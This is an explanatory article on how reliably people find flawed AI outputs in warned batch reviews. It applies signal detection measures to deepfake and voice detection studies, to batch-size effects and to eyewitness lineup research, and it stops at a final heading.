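# Human review of batches of AI outputs when reviewers are warned of errors

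## What is a warned batch review, and how is its reliability measured?

In a warned batch review, a person checks several AI outputs together, knowing beforehand that some of them are or may be flawed. The outputs can be anything an AI system produces, such as text, computer code or medical findings. For example, a manager might receive ten AI-written summaries of reports, with a note that at least one misstates its report, and have to find any that do. The summaries are the batch, the note is the warning, and each summary the manager marks as wrong counts as one accusation.

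Lawmakers have started to rely on similar checks. Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act requires providers to design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively, including by detecting anomalies and disregarding or overriding outputs. The article doesn't specify how many bad outputs the overseer must catch or how many good ones the overseer may reject. Whether such checking works therefore has to be measured, and the result depends a good deal on what the reviewer has to decide.

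### Three forms of the task

The employer in the example could ask the manager to name the one flawed summary. A wrong answer is then two errors, because the manager has missed the flawed summary and flagged a sound one. A random guess among ten summaries is right one time in ten if exactly one is flawed. If two are flawed, the manager will miss at least one, however carefully they read.

When the manager is asked to mark every wrong summary, missing a flawed summary and marking a sound one become separate errors. The manager can now find the flaw but also mark three sound summaries, or mark nothing and miss the flaw. The manager also decides how many summaries to mark, which makes the result harder to interpret, because a long list may reflect careful reading or mere suspicion.

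The employer could also ask the manager to accept or reject the whole batch. The manager can then be right for the wrong reason, by rejecting a flawed batch because of a summary that is actually sound. This form also doesn't suit the example, because if at least one summary is certainly wrong, "reject" is always correct and the manager doesn't need to read anything. An accept-or-reject decision only makes sense when reviewers are warned that the batch may contain a flaw.

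### The measures, from one batch of ten

Suppose that summaries 3 and 8 are wrong, and that the manager, asked to mark every wrong one, accuses 3, 5 and 6.

| Summary | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| True state | sound | sound | flawed | sound | sound | sound | sound | flawed | sound | sound |
| Accused? | no | no | yes | no | yes | yes | no | no | no | no |

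The hit rate (h) is the share of flawed outputs that the reviewer accuses. The manager caught one of two, so h is 50%. The false accusation rate (f) is the share of sound outputs that the reviewer accuses. The manager accused two of eight, so f is 25%. The two rates have different denominators, so they need not add up to 100%.

Precision is the share of accusations that are correct, which here is one of three, or 33%. It matters most to whoever has to act on the accusations by rewriting the summaries or going back to the reports.

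Prevalence is the share of outputs that are in fact flawed, here two of ten, or 20%. It describes the batch and not the reviewer, but precision depends on it. With prevalence p, the expected precision is ph / (ph + (1 − p)f). At the manager's rates this gives 33% when a fifth of the summaries are wrong and about 4% when one in fifty is. (Prevalence may also change how people review, which is a separate matter.)

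Prevalence in turn depends on how the batch was selected. Monitoring can cover every output or only selected samples (Langer, Dachselt and colleagues, *Challenges of Human Oversight*, the report of a 2025 research seminar). *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues, 2024) describes a hiring tool that sets aside the applicants whom the AI has obviously assessed fairly and leaves the rest to a person. If the tool works, that person's batch has a higher prevalence than the system's output as a whole, so precision measured on one will not apply to the other.

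The remaining two measures concern the batch as a whole. The batch false accusation probability is the chance that the reviewer accuses at least one sound output in the batch. This happened in the table, but a single batch shows only whether it happened, so estimating the probability requires either many batches or an assumption about how the reviewer judges outputs. If the manager judges each summary independently and accuses a sound one 25% of the time, the chance of leaving all eight sound summaries alone is 0.75 to the eighth power, about 10%, so the batch false accusation probability is about 90%. This probability rises with the number of sound outputs.

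Exact identification means flagging every flawed output and no sound ones. The manager failed because they missed summary 8, which was flawed, and flagged summaries 5 and 6, which were sound. If we again assume that the judgments are independent, the chance of exact identification was 0.5² × 0.75⁸, or about 2.5%. That assumption simplifies the calculation, but a reviewer who has just found a glaring error may well read the next summary differently.

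None of these figures depends on why the reviewer accused an output. The manager may have marked summary 3 for a clumsy sentence without noticing the wrong sales number. *Beyond Accuracy* (Chen, Zheng and colleagues, 2026), which uses AI models as reviewers, therefore counts "right-reason hits" separately. These are cases where the reviewer rejects a flawed recommendation and names the requirement it violates. The same count makes sense for human reviewers, particularly when somebody has to repair the output afterwards.

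### Sensitivity and threshold

A hit rate alone is not enough to judge how good a reviewer is, since anyone can reach 100% by flagging every output as wrong. Psychologists address this problem with signal detection theory, which grew out of research on perception in the 1950s and applies to yes-or-no judgments on imperfect evidence.

Each summary looks more or less suspicious to the reviewer. Wrong summaries look more suspicious on average, but a correct summary can contain an odd-looking number and a wrong one can read smoothly, so the two groups overlap. In the simplest version of the theory, the reviewer's impressions form two overlapping bell curves of equal width along a scale of suspicion, one for correct summaries and one for wrong ones. Sensitivity, written d′ ("d-prime"), is the distance between the centres of the curves, in standard deviations. The threshold is the point on the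 scale above which the reviewer accuses a summary of being wrong.

Both can be worked out from the two rates. Benk and Miller (2026), in *Same Performance, Hidden Bias*, give the usual formulas, which in the notation used here are

d′ = z(h) − z(f)

c = −½ [z(h) + z(f)]

where z converts a proportion into standard deviations from the middle of a bell curve, so that z(50%) is 0, z(25%) is −0.67 and z(75%) is +0.67. The number c locates the threshold relative to the midpoint between the curves. A positive c means that the reviewer wants a lot of evidence before accusing, a negative c that a little is enough.

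The manager, with a hit rate (h) of 50% and a false accusation rate (f) of 25%, has a d′ of 0.67 and a c of +0.34. Suppose the same manager becomes more suspicious, and the threshold c falls to −0.34. d′ stays at 0.67 because the manager is no better at telling flawed summaries from sound ones. The manager now finds 50% more flaws, as h rises to 75%, but also accuses twice as many sound summaries, as f rises to 50%.

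Gan and Gan (2026), in *Maintaining Human Verification Capacity under Automation*, quantify this trade-off in a model of an organisation whose staff must find errors after an automated checker fails. When the staff tolerate false alarms on 20% of sound work instead of 5%, they detect 50.6% of errors instead of 21.5%. Their skill is the same in both cases, with a d′ of about 0.86, but someone who saw only the detection rates would conclude that it had more than doubled.

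The sign of c depends on what the researcher treats as the thing to detect. In *Beyond AI advice* (2026), people try to distinguish correct advice from incorrect advice, so a negative c describes someone inclined to accept the AI's recommendation, the opposite of a reviewer quick to call outputs flawed. Another problem is that z has no finite value at 0% or 100%, and a reviewer who sees only two flawed outputs will often score one or the other. Researchers apply small standard corrections, as Chen and colleagues do, but it is better to collect more batches. If the two curves differ in width, d′ changes with the threshold and no longer measures skill alone. Many researchers then plot h against f over a range of thresholds and use the area under that curve to measure skill.

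The theory also shows how much the three forms of the task can differ. Suppose a much better reviewer, with a d′ of 2, reviews a batch of ten outputs with exactly one flawed output, again judging each output independently. When the reviewer has to name the flawed output, the best strategy is to pick the most suspicious-looking one, which requires no threshold and is right about 67% of the time.

When the same reviewer has to mark every flawed output and sets the threshold midway between the curves, h is 84% and f is 16%. Exact identification then succeeds only about 18% of the time, because the reviewer can wrongly mark any of the nine sound outputs. The best possible threshold, which is much stricter, raises this to about 42%. If the reviewer instead rejects the whole batch whenever any output crosses the midway threshold, they reject about 97% of batches with one flaw, but also 82% of batches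 with none. The reviewer's skill is the same in each case, so a figure for how often reviewers are right means very little without knowing which question they had to answer.

### Signal detection applied to the oversight of AI

Langer, Baum and Schlicker (2024), in *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems*, propose this theory as a framework for human oversight of AI. They define effective oversight as oversight that reliably reduces the risks of using a system, and argue that reliable error detection is crucial to it. They separate what affects people's sensitivity to errors from what affects their response bias, or threshold, which is their tendency to report an error given the evidence they perceive. They group these influences by whether they come from the task, the system or the person.

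The separation is useful because the remedies differ. Better access to the original reports might help the manager see which summaries are wrong. A stern memo about the consequences of mistakes might only lower the manager's threshold for flagging a summary.

Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026), in *Keeping an Eye on AI*, build on this work and list three preconditions for successful monitoring. The relevant information has to be available, and the overseer has to notice it and interpret it correctly. A manager who has only the summaries lacks the information. One who has the reports but never reaches the contradicting figure on page 40 fails to notice it, and one who sees the figure but puts the difference down to rounding misinterprets it. The first two failures look like limits on sensitivity. Interpretation probably involves both sensitivity and the threshold, since Gaube and colleagues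 say it depends partly on the perceived downsides of errors and of interventions, which are a standard reason for people to move their thresholds.

The 2024 framework counts unfair outputs as errors, as well as inaccurate ones, and reliability is harder to measure for unfairness. An inaccurate summary conflicts with its report, but someone must choose a standard of fairness before an output can be called unfair. Langer, Lazar and Baum (2025) point out in *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* that the competing definitions of fairness cannot all be satisfied at once. The same accusation can be a hit under one definition and a false accusation under another, so h and f cannot be calculated until someone chooses a standard.

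Some unfairness also appears only across a set of outputs. Gaube and colleagues give the example of fairness between groups, which overseers monitor across many decisions. Ten assessments of job applicants might each be defensible even though the set as a whole rates women unfairly low. Marking outputs individually is unsuited to finding this problem. A reviewer judging the whole batch could in principle notice it, though ten cases would rarely be enough to establish it.

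### Why accuracy misleads

The most familiar measure of performance is accuracy, the share of all judgments that are correct. In the table, the manager judged seven of the ten summaries correctly (one hit and six sound summaries left unflagged), for an accuracy of 70%. A colleague who flagged nothing would have scored 80%, even without reading the summaries.

The more suspicious version of the manager, with h at 75% and f at 50%, has an expected accuracy of 55%, which looks like a decline from the cautious version's 70%. But if eight of the ten summaries had been wrong instead of two, the cautious version would score 55% and the suspicious one 70%. Sensitivity is the same in all four cases. Samara, in *Signal detection theory with multilevel models for dyadic judgments*, criticizes the use of raw accuracy scores in psychology generally because they mix sensitivity with response bias and also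 shift with unequal base rates (here, prevalence). Chen and colleagues add that the two explanations for a change in accuracy have opposite implications for design. A reviewer who cannot tell correct summaries from wrong ones needs better evidence or training, while one who is merely too suspicious needs a different threshold.

Accuracy is less of a problem as a measure when exactly one output is flawed and the reviewer must name it, because the result doesn't depend on the reviewer's threshold for flagging an output. But 50% correct is still a much better performance with ten outputs than with two, where guessing would also get 50%.

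### Why a study needs batches with no flaw

A study in which every batch contains a flaw can still measure some false accusations, because most outputs in such a batch are sound. But it cannot show how reviewers behave when a batch has no flaws.

The gap is widest for the accept-or-reject verdict. If every batch is flawed, a reviewer who rejects all of them has a perfect record, and researchers cannot tell that reviewer from an excellent one. In the name-one form, the reviewer can name only one output, and so accuses a sound output only when they miss the flaw. The reviewer with a d′ of 2 would accuse a sound output in about 33% of ten-output batches that contain one flaw. If a batch had no flaw and the reviewer still had to name an output, the same reviewer would accuse a sound one every time. Flawless batches are informative here only if reviewers may answer "none of them".

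If researchers mark every flawed output, they can calculate a false accusation rate using only batches that contain errors, but that rate covers only sound outputs reviewed alongside a real error. A reviewer who finds a blatant mistake may feel that it explains the warning and read the other outputs less carefully. One who finds nothing but believes the warning has reason to reread the batch and lower the threshold for calling something an error until an output meets it. Only flawless batches put every reviewer who reads correctly in that second position.

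Flawless batches make the warning hard to word, because "at least one of these is wrong" is false of them. The researcher can tell reviewers that the batch may contain errors, which is honest but weaker than the warning under study, or can keep the stronger wording and deceive them, which works only until they stop believing it. Tests of human oversight under the AI Act would face the same choice, because without flawless batches an overseer who overrode everything would pass.

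## How often do warned people pick out the one fake in a set?

The published experiment closest to this task used videos instead of summaries. In *Deepfake detection with and without content warnings*, Lewis, Vu and colleagues (2023) showed people in the UK five clips of the actor Tom Cruise. One was a deepfake, a video made with AI to look real. The researchers warned some of the viewers that at least one clip was fake and asked them to select the fakes. Only 21.6% of the warned viewers selected the deepfake and nothing else.

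### The experiment

The researchers recruited 1,093 adults through Lucid, a company that supplies survey participants, and randomly assigned them to three groups. They dropped 13 people who had already seen the deepfake, which left 1,080. Everyone first watched a one-minute excerpt from an interview with Cruise to get used to his face and way of speaking. Chris Ume, a visual effects artist, made the deepfake, which was the fourth of the five clips.

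| | Control group | Unwarned group | Warned group |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 361 | 354 | 365 |
| Clips | five genuine | four genuine, one deepfake | four genuine, one deepfake |
| Warning | none | none | at least one clip is a deepfake |
| Question | Was anything out of the ordinary? | Was anything out of the ordinary? | Which clips are fake? |
| Result | 34.1% said yes | 32.9% said yes | 21.6% selected the deepfake alone |

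People who weren't warned were no more likely to notice something odd when the deepfake was there than when it wasn't. The margin of error on the difference is about seven percentage points either way, so the experiment could have missed a small effect.

People who had noticed something odd then had to say which clip it was in. In both groups, they most often chose the second clip, a genuine video of the same man who appeared in the deepfake. In the unwarned group, the deepfake was the next most common choice.

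People who already knew about deepfakes were 11.6 percentage points more likely to report something odd, and younger people were 5.3 points more likely for every ten years' difference in age. But Lewis and colleagues found no reliable sign that either group reported more when a deepfake was actually present. In signal detection terms, they had a lower threshold for reporting but not demonstrably better sensitivity.

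### Who made up the other 78.4%

About 45% of the warned participants selected more than one clip. Only one clip was fake, so each of them selected at least one genuine clip, even if they also caught the deepfake. The other 55% selected a single clip, and 60.7% of them chose a genuine one, which adds another 33% of the warned group. In total, 78.4% of warned participants selected at least one genuine clip.

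| Choice | Share of warned group | People (approx.) |
|---|---|---|
| The deepfake alone | 21.6% | 79 |
| One genuine clip | 33.4% | 122 |
| Two or more clips | 45% | 164 |

Everyone who failed therefore accused at least one genuine clip, and the batch false accusation probability was 78.4%. Lewis and colleagues report this in their abstract, but in the introduction they write that "nearly half" of participants believed one or more genuine videos to be fake. That matches the 45% who selected several clips but leaves out everyone who selected a single wrong one, so 78.4% is the correct figure.

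The article doesn't report which clips the 45% selected, so the ordinary hit rate could be anywhere from 22% (if none of their selections included the deepfake) to 67% (if all of them did), and the false accusation rate per clip anywhere from 20% to 53%. The researchers have put their data online, so readers could presumably calculate the exact rates.

People who selected a single clip were right 39.3% of the time, clearly better than the 20% expected from a blind guess among five. That corresponds to a d′ of about 0.7, close to the manager's in the ten-summaries example. The estimate is rough because these people chose to stop at one clip and may have been the ones who saw something definite. The 20% baseline also assumes that a guesser is equally likely to pick any clip, which is doubtful because unwarned viewers were suspicious of the second one.

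Confidence, having heard of deepfakes before, familiarity with Cruise and skill with social media did not predict who would pick out the fake. Heavy internet users did 9.9 points worse than others, but the gap shrank and was no longer statistically significant once the researchers accounted for age and other traits. With only 365 people, the experiment could easily have missed modest relationships.

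Age was the only trait associated with success, and the success rate rose by about 3.3 percentage points with every ten years of age. Older people may be better at spotting deepfakes, or they may just flag fewer clips as fake. Younger people in the unwarned groups were quicker to call something odd, and under this scoring rule even one extra flag counts as failure.

### How far the 21.6% can be trusted

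The experiment used one deepfake of one actor, so the 21.6% may depend as much on Ume's clip as on the viewers. More viewers would probably have picked out a cruder fake.

Accounts of the procedure also differ. The Royal Society's *The online information environment* (2022), the report for which the team did the work, describes a random order of clips for the unwarned viewers and a warning that "one of the five" was fake. The 2023 article is probably the better guide, because it quotes the warning itself ("at least one") and identifies the fourth clip as the deepfake throughout. If the deepfake did always come fourth, nobody can separate the effect of its position from the effect of its being fake.

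The wording matters more than the order. A person who hears that one of five clips is fake should select one, but a person who hears that "at least one" is fake has no reason to stop at one. Some of the 45% may just have been following the warning as worded.

No warned group watched five genuine clips, so nobody knows how many people would have called a clip fake when none was, or how often they would have picked the fourth clip.

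The scoring rule also counts only exact identification, so a viewer who caught the deepfake but also flagged one genuine clip would fail. That viewer would still have been quite useful to a platform that sends every flagged clip to an expert. The strict rule also lowers the score for guessing. Someone who guessed blindly, but selected a single clip as often as these participants did, would succeed only 11% of the time.

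### Did the warning double detection?

In an earlier working paper, *Do Content Warnings Help People Spot a Deepfake?*, the same team reported that a warning raised detection from 10.7% to 21.6%. The press reported the comparison in January 2022, and The Independent's *Tom Cruise test shows people can’t detect fake videos* gave the figures as 10% and 20%. The comparison no longer appears in the abstract of the 2023 article.

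Dropping the comparison was right, because the two groups had different tasks. Unwarned viewers were asked whether they had noticed anything out of the ordinary, and only the 32.9% who said yes went on to point to a clip. The other two-thirds had no chance to identify the deepfake, even if they would have picked it when pressed. Warned viewers all selected at least one clip, and if each had picked just one at random, 20% would have been right. The change of question could therefore explain the rise from 10.7% among unwarned viewers to 21.6% among warned viewers, even if the warning made no one better at spotting the fake.

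The opposite conclusion, that warnings don't help people spot a fake, is just as hard to support. Lewis and colleagues had no unwarned group answer the same question, so they cannot know whether the warning helped viewers see more. Yet their working paper, as quoted in University College Oxford's *Deepfake technology* (2022), concludes that warning labels "do not enable individuals to simply look closer and see the irregularities", and they repeat the point in the published article.

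An unwarned group is hard to create, since asking people which clips are fake is itself a warning. A study could instead ask everyone to rate how natural each clip looks and tell only half of them about the deepfake.

### How well people judge one item at a time

In most deepfake research, people judge each item separately, which makes it easier to calculate hit rates and false accusation rates. In *As good as chance*, a meta-analysis of 56 papers with 86,155 participants, average accuracy was 55.5% overall and 57.3% for video. Both confidence intervals include 50%, the score expected from guessing. Training, help from AI and exaggerating the fakes' features raised accuracy to 65.1%.

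The meta-analysis also reports a lower figure, a 39% chance of detecting a deepfake. It comes from a somewhat different set of results, but the two figures can both be right, because people who tend to call things real will miss most fakes and still get more than half of all items right.

The averages cover very different material. Lewis and colleagues cite Groh and colleagues, who found that people did better than chance with speeches by well-known politicians when asked directly whether a video was fake. They also cite Ternovski and colleagues, whose participants couldn't tell a video of an actor playing a politician from a deepfake version of it. Knowing how a politician normally looks and sounds might explain the difference, although familiarity with Cruise didn't help in the five-clip experiment.

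Fakes seem to be harder to spot in still images than in videos. *From GAN-Based Models to GPT-5* (2026), a study of fake face photographs, identifies nine earlier experiments, and in many of them untrained people performed near chance. University of Florida researchers (2026) also found that people performed at chance on images but were right about two-thirds of the time on videos, where movement and timing gave them more clues. In *Human–AI Ensembles Improve Deepfake Detection in Low-to-Medium Quality Videos*, Postiglione, Gortner and Subrahmanian (2026) found that people were 78% accurate on phone videos of everyday activities, compared with 54% for automated detectors.

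Fakes from newer video generators are harder to spot. For *DF26*, Shykula, Yermakov and colleagues (2026) used seven generators released between July 2025 and March 2026 to make fake clips of people speaking in public. They mixed these with real clips and with fakes from two other collections, CelebDF++ and DeepSpeak v2. An estimated 118 people, mostly students at technical universities, judged 30 silent five-second clips per session. They weren't told that half the clips were fake. They recognised 52.6% of the new fakes, compared with 74.5% and 69.8% of those in the other two collections. In all three collections, they correctly identified about three-quarters of the real clips.

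The students did better than Shykula and colleagues suggest when they describe 52.6% as barely above chance. The students called real DF26 clips fake only 24.0% of the time, and if they had been unable to tell the difference, they would have called fakes fake at about the same rate. The researchers apply this reasoning to their most convincing generator, a version of LTX 2.3 that animates the first frame of a real video. Viewers recognised 25.2% of its clips, about what one would expect if they saw nothing wrong. For Grok Imagine 1.0, the figure was 76.5%. An experiment with a single deepfake could have produced a rate anywhere in that range.

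With voices, accuracy has fallen mostly on genuine recordings. For *Eroding Trust in Real Speech*, Müller and Choong (2026) collected 35,532 judgments from 1,768 listeners and compared them with a similar study from 2021. Listeners' accuracy on real voices had fallen from 72.7% to 64.1%. Their accuracy on fake voices had barely changed, from 72.9% to 71.2%, according to the project's own page, Fraunhofer AISEC's *Human Perception of Audio Deepfakes* (2026).

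These are the results converted to the measures used for the manager. The d′ and c values are approximate because they are calculated from the overall rates.

| Material | Hit rate (h) | False accusation rate (f) | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DF26 videos (Shykula and colleagues) | 52.6% | 24.0% | 0.77 | +0.32 |
| CelebDF++ videos (Shykula and colleagues) | 74.5% | 24.5% | 1.35 | +0.02 |
| DeepSpeak v2 videos (Shykula and colleagues) | 69.8% | 27.2% | 1.13 | +0.04 |
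| Voices, 2021 study | 72.9% | 27.3% | 1.21 | 0.00 |
| Voices, 2026 study (Müller and Choong) | 71.2% | 35.9% | 0.92 | −0.10 |

Müller and Choong call the change in their results a "skepticism shift". In the table, the threshold drops slightly, but sensitivity changes more. Listeners still catch about as many fakes as before, but they also mistake more real people for fakes.

One recent result is far out of line with the rest. In *Deepfake Synthesis vs. Detection* (2026), people recognised 70.7% of fake videos, and 98.9% of the videos they called fake were fake. The paper reports a d′ of 7.01. By the usual formula, a d′ that high at that hit rate would mean people mistook fewer than one in ten billion real videos for fakes. No experiment could measure a rate that low, so at least the d′ is best ignored.

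Most of these figures probably overstate how well people detect fakes they come across online. Josephs, Fosco and Oliva, in *Effects of Browsing Conditions and Visual Alert Design on Human Susceptibility*, found that brief viewing, poor video quality and divided attention each lowered detection.

### Comparing sets with single items

Surveys that score a whole set of clips at once tend to produce alarming headlines. Which? (2026), a UK consumer organisation, showed 514 adults three of four social media videos, two of them real and two deepfakes. Its press release led with the 70% who failed to classify all three correctly, but random guessing would fail 87.5% of the time. In the full results, 30% of people got all three right, about 41% got two, 21% got one and 8% got none. Overall, they classified about 64% of the clips correctly, which is typical for video.

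In a similar survey, Finder's *The rise of AI scams* (2025), only 3.7% of people classified all eight celebrity clips correctly, and the average person got 4.8 right. One clip was a Tom Cruise deepfake, which 69% thought was real. In a 2026 survey covered by SecurityBrief UK, the organisers told people beforehand that some of the 16 images and videos were AI-made. No UK respondent got all 16 right, and the best score was 14.

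This makes the result of Lewis and colleagues less surprising. The students correctly flagged 52.6% of the fakes in DF26 and wrongly flagged 24.0% of the real clips. A viewer with those rates who judged five clips independently, one of them fake, would flag only the fake about 18% of the time. If the same viewer had to name the most suspicious clip, they would be right about 42% of the time. Lewis and colleagues observed 21.6% for exact identification and 39.3% among people who selected one clip.

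The match is partly luck, since the fakes were different and the warned viewers knew that at least one clip was fake. But it means that mediocre sensitivity and a rule against any mistake are enough to explain a figure as low as 21.6%. That rule is harder to meet as the set grows.

### Why a deepfake is not an AI mistake

Finding a fake among genuine videos differs from finding a mistake among AI outputs. Viewers of deepfakes have to decide where a clip came from, while the manager knows that AI wrote all ten summaries and has to find out which are wrong. Signs of AI production, such as the distorted hands and overly smooth skin that Which? tells people to look for, don't help if the correct outputs have them too.

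The reviewers also have different evidence to work with. Someone watching a five-second clip usually has only the clip, and the best generators may leave no visible flaws. A manager who has the reports can check each summary against its source, so the manager's hit rate could be much higher than the rates for deepfakes, or lower if the reports are too long to check properly. The deepfake results can't show which is the case.

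The tendency to flag several items as fake could carry over more easily, because it depends on how people understand "at least one" as well as on what they can see, and the manager's note uses the same wording.

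## How do false accusations change as the batch grows?

Each output added to a batch gives the reviewer another chance to make a false accusation. How fast false accusations increase depends on whether the reviewer can mark any number of outputs or must choose one.

### Marking every flawed output

Suppose that exactly one output in a batch of n is flawed, that the manager marks everything they think is wrong, and that each judgment is independent of the others. The manager marks the flawed output with probability h. They leave any particular sound output alone with probability 1 − f, and they have to do this n − 1 times to leave all the sound ones alone. So:

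exact identification = h(1 − f)^(n−1)

batch false accusation probability = 1 − (1 − f)^(n−1)

A manager who catches 70% of flawed summaries and accuses 10% of sound ones would have a d′ of about 1.8, higher than any of the video and voice results converted earlier.

| Outputs in the batch | Exact identification | Chance of accusing at least one sound output | Expected number of sound outputs accused | Correct share of expected accusations |
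|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 46% | 34% | 0.4 | 64% |
| 20 | 9% | 86% | 1.9 | 27% |
| 50 | 0.4% | 99% | 4.9 | 12.5% |

The manager is equally skilled in every row. With 20 summaries, they still catch the wrong one 70% of the time, but they usually flag one or two correct ones as well.

Better detection alone would barely help. If the manager always caught the flawed summary in a batch of 20, the chance of flagging it and no others would rise only from 9% to 14%. With detection unchanged, that chance would rise to 58% if the manager wrongly flagged 1% of sound summaries instead of 10% (the rate f).

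Unlike the other columns, the last column falls because flaws become rarer, from 20% of summaries in a batch of 5 to 2% in a batch of 50. If a fifth of the summaries were wrong in every batch, 64% of expected accusations would be correct at any size. But exact identification would fall even faster, because the manager would have to catch every flawed summary. With 10 flawed summaries among 50, the manager would identify exactly those 10 in about one in 2,400 batches.

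Splitting the work into smaller batches doesn't change these totals by itself. A manager who reviews 50 summaries in ten batches of five, with the same h and f, still accuses 4.9 sound summaries on average. Smaller batches help only if people review them differently, or if someone can tell the manager which batch contains the flaw.

### Does the chance of an error rise exponentially?

In the introduction to their deepfake study, Lewis and colleagues incorrectly write that the likelihood of a classification error "increases exponentially" with the number of videos. In their example, a viewer is right 65% of the time about both real and fake videos, so the chance of classifying five videos without a mistake is 0.65⁵, or 11.6%.

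| Videos | Chance of a perfect score | Chance of at least one error | Expected number of errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 65% | 35% | 0.35 |
| 5 | 11.6% | 88.4% | 1.75 |
| 10 | 1.3% | 98.7% | 3.5 |

The chance of a perfect score falls exponentially, since each video multiplies it by 0.65. The chance of at least one error rises quickly at first and then levels off just below 100%. The first video adds 35 percentage points, the fifth about 6 and the tenth less than one. The expected number of errors grows linearly.

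For this viewer, increasing the batch from 10 videos to 20 barely changes the chance of at least one error, because an error was already nearly certain. But it doubles the number of errors that somebody has to clear up.

### Reviewers who adjust, and reviewers who run out of time

The formulas hold h and f fixed, so they assume a manager is just as ready to accuse a summary in a batch of 50 as in a batch of five. A manager who knows that only one summary is wrong should demand more evidence in the larger batch. With the same d′ and the best threshold for each batch size, the rate of exact identification would be about 47% for batches of 5, 27% for batches of 20 and 18% for batches of 50. If the manager kept the same threshold for every size, the rate for batches of 50 would be 0.4%.

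A manager who uses a stricter threshold misses more flaws. Suppose the employer wants no more than a 10% chance that the manager accuses at least one sound summary in a batch. The manager could then accuse at most 2.6% of sound summaries in a batch of five, 0.6% in a batch of 20 and 0.2% in a batch of 50. The share of flawed summaries they catch would fall to 45%, 23% and 15%, respectively.

Hit rates can also fall because the reviewer doesn't check everything. *More Claims, Less Evidence* (2026) examines audits that check a random sample of the claims in a text, and assumes that every check is correct. Even so, a few hidden errors become easier to miss as the text grows, because the sample covers a smaller share of the claims. The paper recommends checking more claims as the text grows or limiting the text's length.

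The same applies to a manager who has time to read only 10 of 50 summaries. They have a one-in-five chance of reading the one with the error, so their hit rate drops from 70% to 14%. They also accuse about one sound summary on average instead of five. Precision stays at 12.5%, but someone who saw only the shorter list of accusations could easily think the manager had been more careful.

### Naming exactly one output

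A reviewer who must name one output can never accuse more than one sound output, however large the batch. The difficulty now is that the flawed output has to look worse than every sound one. Signal detection theory gives the chance of success as

P(correct) = ∫ φ(x − d′) Φ(x)^(n−1) dx

where the integral runs over all values of x. Here φ is the height of the standard bell curve and Φ(x) is the share of the curve below x. The flawed output has some level of suspicion x, and φ(x − d′) describes how likely each level is. Any one sound output looks less suspicious than that with probability Φ(x), and all n − 1 of them do with probability Φ(x)^(n−1). The integral adds up the chances over every possible x.

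Psychologists usually look up the answer in a table. *A revised table of d' for M-alternative forced choice* (Hacker and Ratcliff, 1979) replaces an older table that had occasional errors in the first decimal place. The revised table shows how much sensitivity a reviewer needs to be right half the time.

| Outputs in the batch | 2 | 5 | 10 | 16 | 32 | 256 | 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
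| d′ needed for 50% correct | 0 | 1.02 | 1.47 | 1.73 | 2.05 | 2.82 | 3.24 |

The requirement rises more and more slowly as the batch grows. Green and Dai (1991), in *Probability of being correct with 1 of M orthogonal signals*, recalculated the values and got almost exactly the same results. They also give an approximation that helps explain the pattern. How bad the worst-looking sound output appears follows a roughly bell-shaped distribution, with an average close to the figure in the table. To be right half the time, the reviewer needs the flawed output to look about as bad, on average, as the worst-looking sound one. Adding more sound outputs makes the worst of them look worse, but by less each time.

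By this calculation, the manager with a d′ of 1.8 would name the flawed summary about 74% of the time in a batch of five, 49% in a batch of 20 and 35% in a batch of 50. Random guessing would succeed 20%, 5% and 2% of the time. The manager's chance of accusing at least one sound summary is therefore 26%, 51% and 65%, compared with 34%, 86% and 99% when they mark everything that looks wrong. When naming only one summary, the manager has the advantage of knowing that exactly one is flawed.

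A warning that a batch contains an error has to be correct. If an employer split 50 summaries, only one of them flawed, into ten batches of five and made a manager name a flawed summary in each batch, at least nine of the ten accusations would be false.

Letting the reviewer answer "none of them" avoids those forced accusations. The reviewer then names the most suspicious output only if it crosses the threshold. If 10% of sound outputs would cross that threshold, the chance of a false accusation in a flawless batch of n outputs is 1 − 0.9ⁿ, or 41% with five outputs, 88% with 20 and over 99% with 50. Because the reviewer can accuse only one output, the risk to each falls from 8% to 4% to 2% across those batch sizes. If reviewers can mark as many outputs as they like, the risk to each stays at 10%.

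### Lineups of different sizes

Police lineups follow the rule just described. A witness views a suspect, who may or may not be the culprit, among several "fillers" whom the police know to be innocent. The witness either picks someone or rejects the whole lineup.

In *The effects of lineup size on the processes underlying eyewitness decisions*, Menne, Winter and colleagues (2023) tested how the number of people in a lineup affects witnesses' decisions. Participants in Germany watched a roughly two-minute video of four football hooligans attacking a rival fan. They then saw four lineups, one for each attacker. Two of the lineups contained the attacker, and the other two replaced him with an innocent suspect, an actor from a second version of the video that the participant hadn't seen. The researchers told participants that a lineup might not contain anyone from the video.

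In the first experiment, 1,537 people saw lineups of three or six photographs. In the second, 1,596 people saw lineups of two or five. Some participants saw all the photographs together (simultaneous lineups) and others saw them one at a time (sequential lineups). The percentages here come from the researchers' published counts.

| Lineup | People in it | Picked the culprit, when present | Picked someone innocent, when the culprit was absent | Average risk per innocent person, when the culprit was absent |
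|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sequential | 3 | 50.5% | 58.5% | 19.5% |
| Sequential | 6 | 34.7% | 63.7% | 10.6% |
| Simultaneous | 3 | 48.8% | 42.5% | 14.2% |
| Simultaneous | 6 | 37.0% | 44.0% | 7.3% |
| Sequential | 2 | 61.2% | 51.5% | 25.7% |
| Sequential | 5 | 39.9% | 65.0% | 13.0% |
| Simultaneous | 2 | 55.1% | 38.4% | 19.2% |
| Simultaneous | 5 | 40.6% | 44.0% | 8.8% |

In every comparison, witnesses who saw the larger lineup were more likely to pick someone innocent, but any given innocent person was less likely to be picked. Going from three to six people in the sequential lineups raised the chance of a false accusation by about five percentage points. Those accusations were spread over twice as many people, so the average risk to each fell by almost half.

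A later experiment with larger lineups found the same pattern. Fitzgerald, Rubínová and colleagues (2025), in *Eyewitness Lineup Identity (ELI) database*, showed 1,584 Canadian students short videos of thefts, then lineups of 6, 9 or 12 people. When the culprit was absent, the students accused someone in about 29%, 39% and 41% of their decisions, respectively. The estimated risk to each person in the lineup was 4.9%, 4.3% and 3.4%, but these differences were not statistically significant.

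From the way students spread their choices, Fitzgerald and colleagues also estimated that the lineups of 6, 9 and 12 contained only about 4.0, 5.3 and 6.6 plausible candidates. Similarly, adding ten obviously correct summaries to a batch should hardly increase the chance of a false accusation, while adding ten with odd-looking numbers could increase it a lot.

### Why false accusations rose less than the formula predicts

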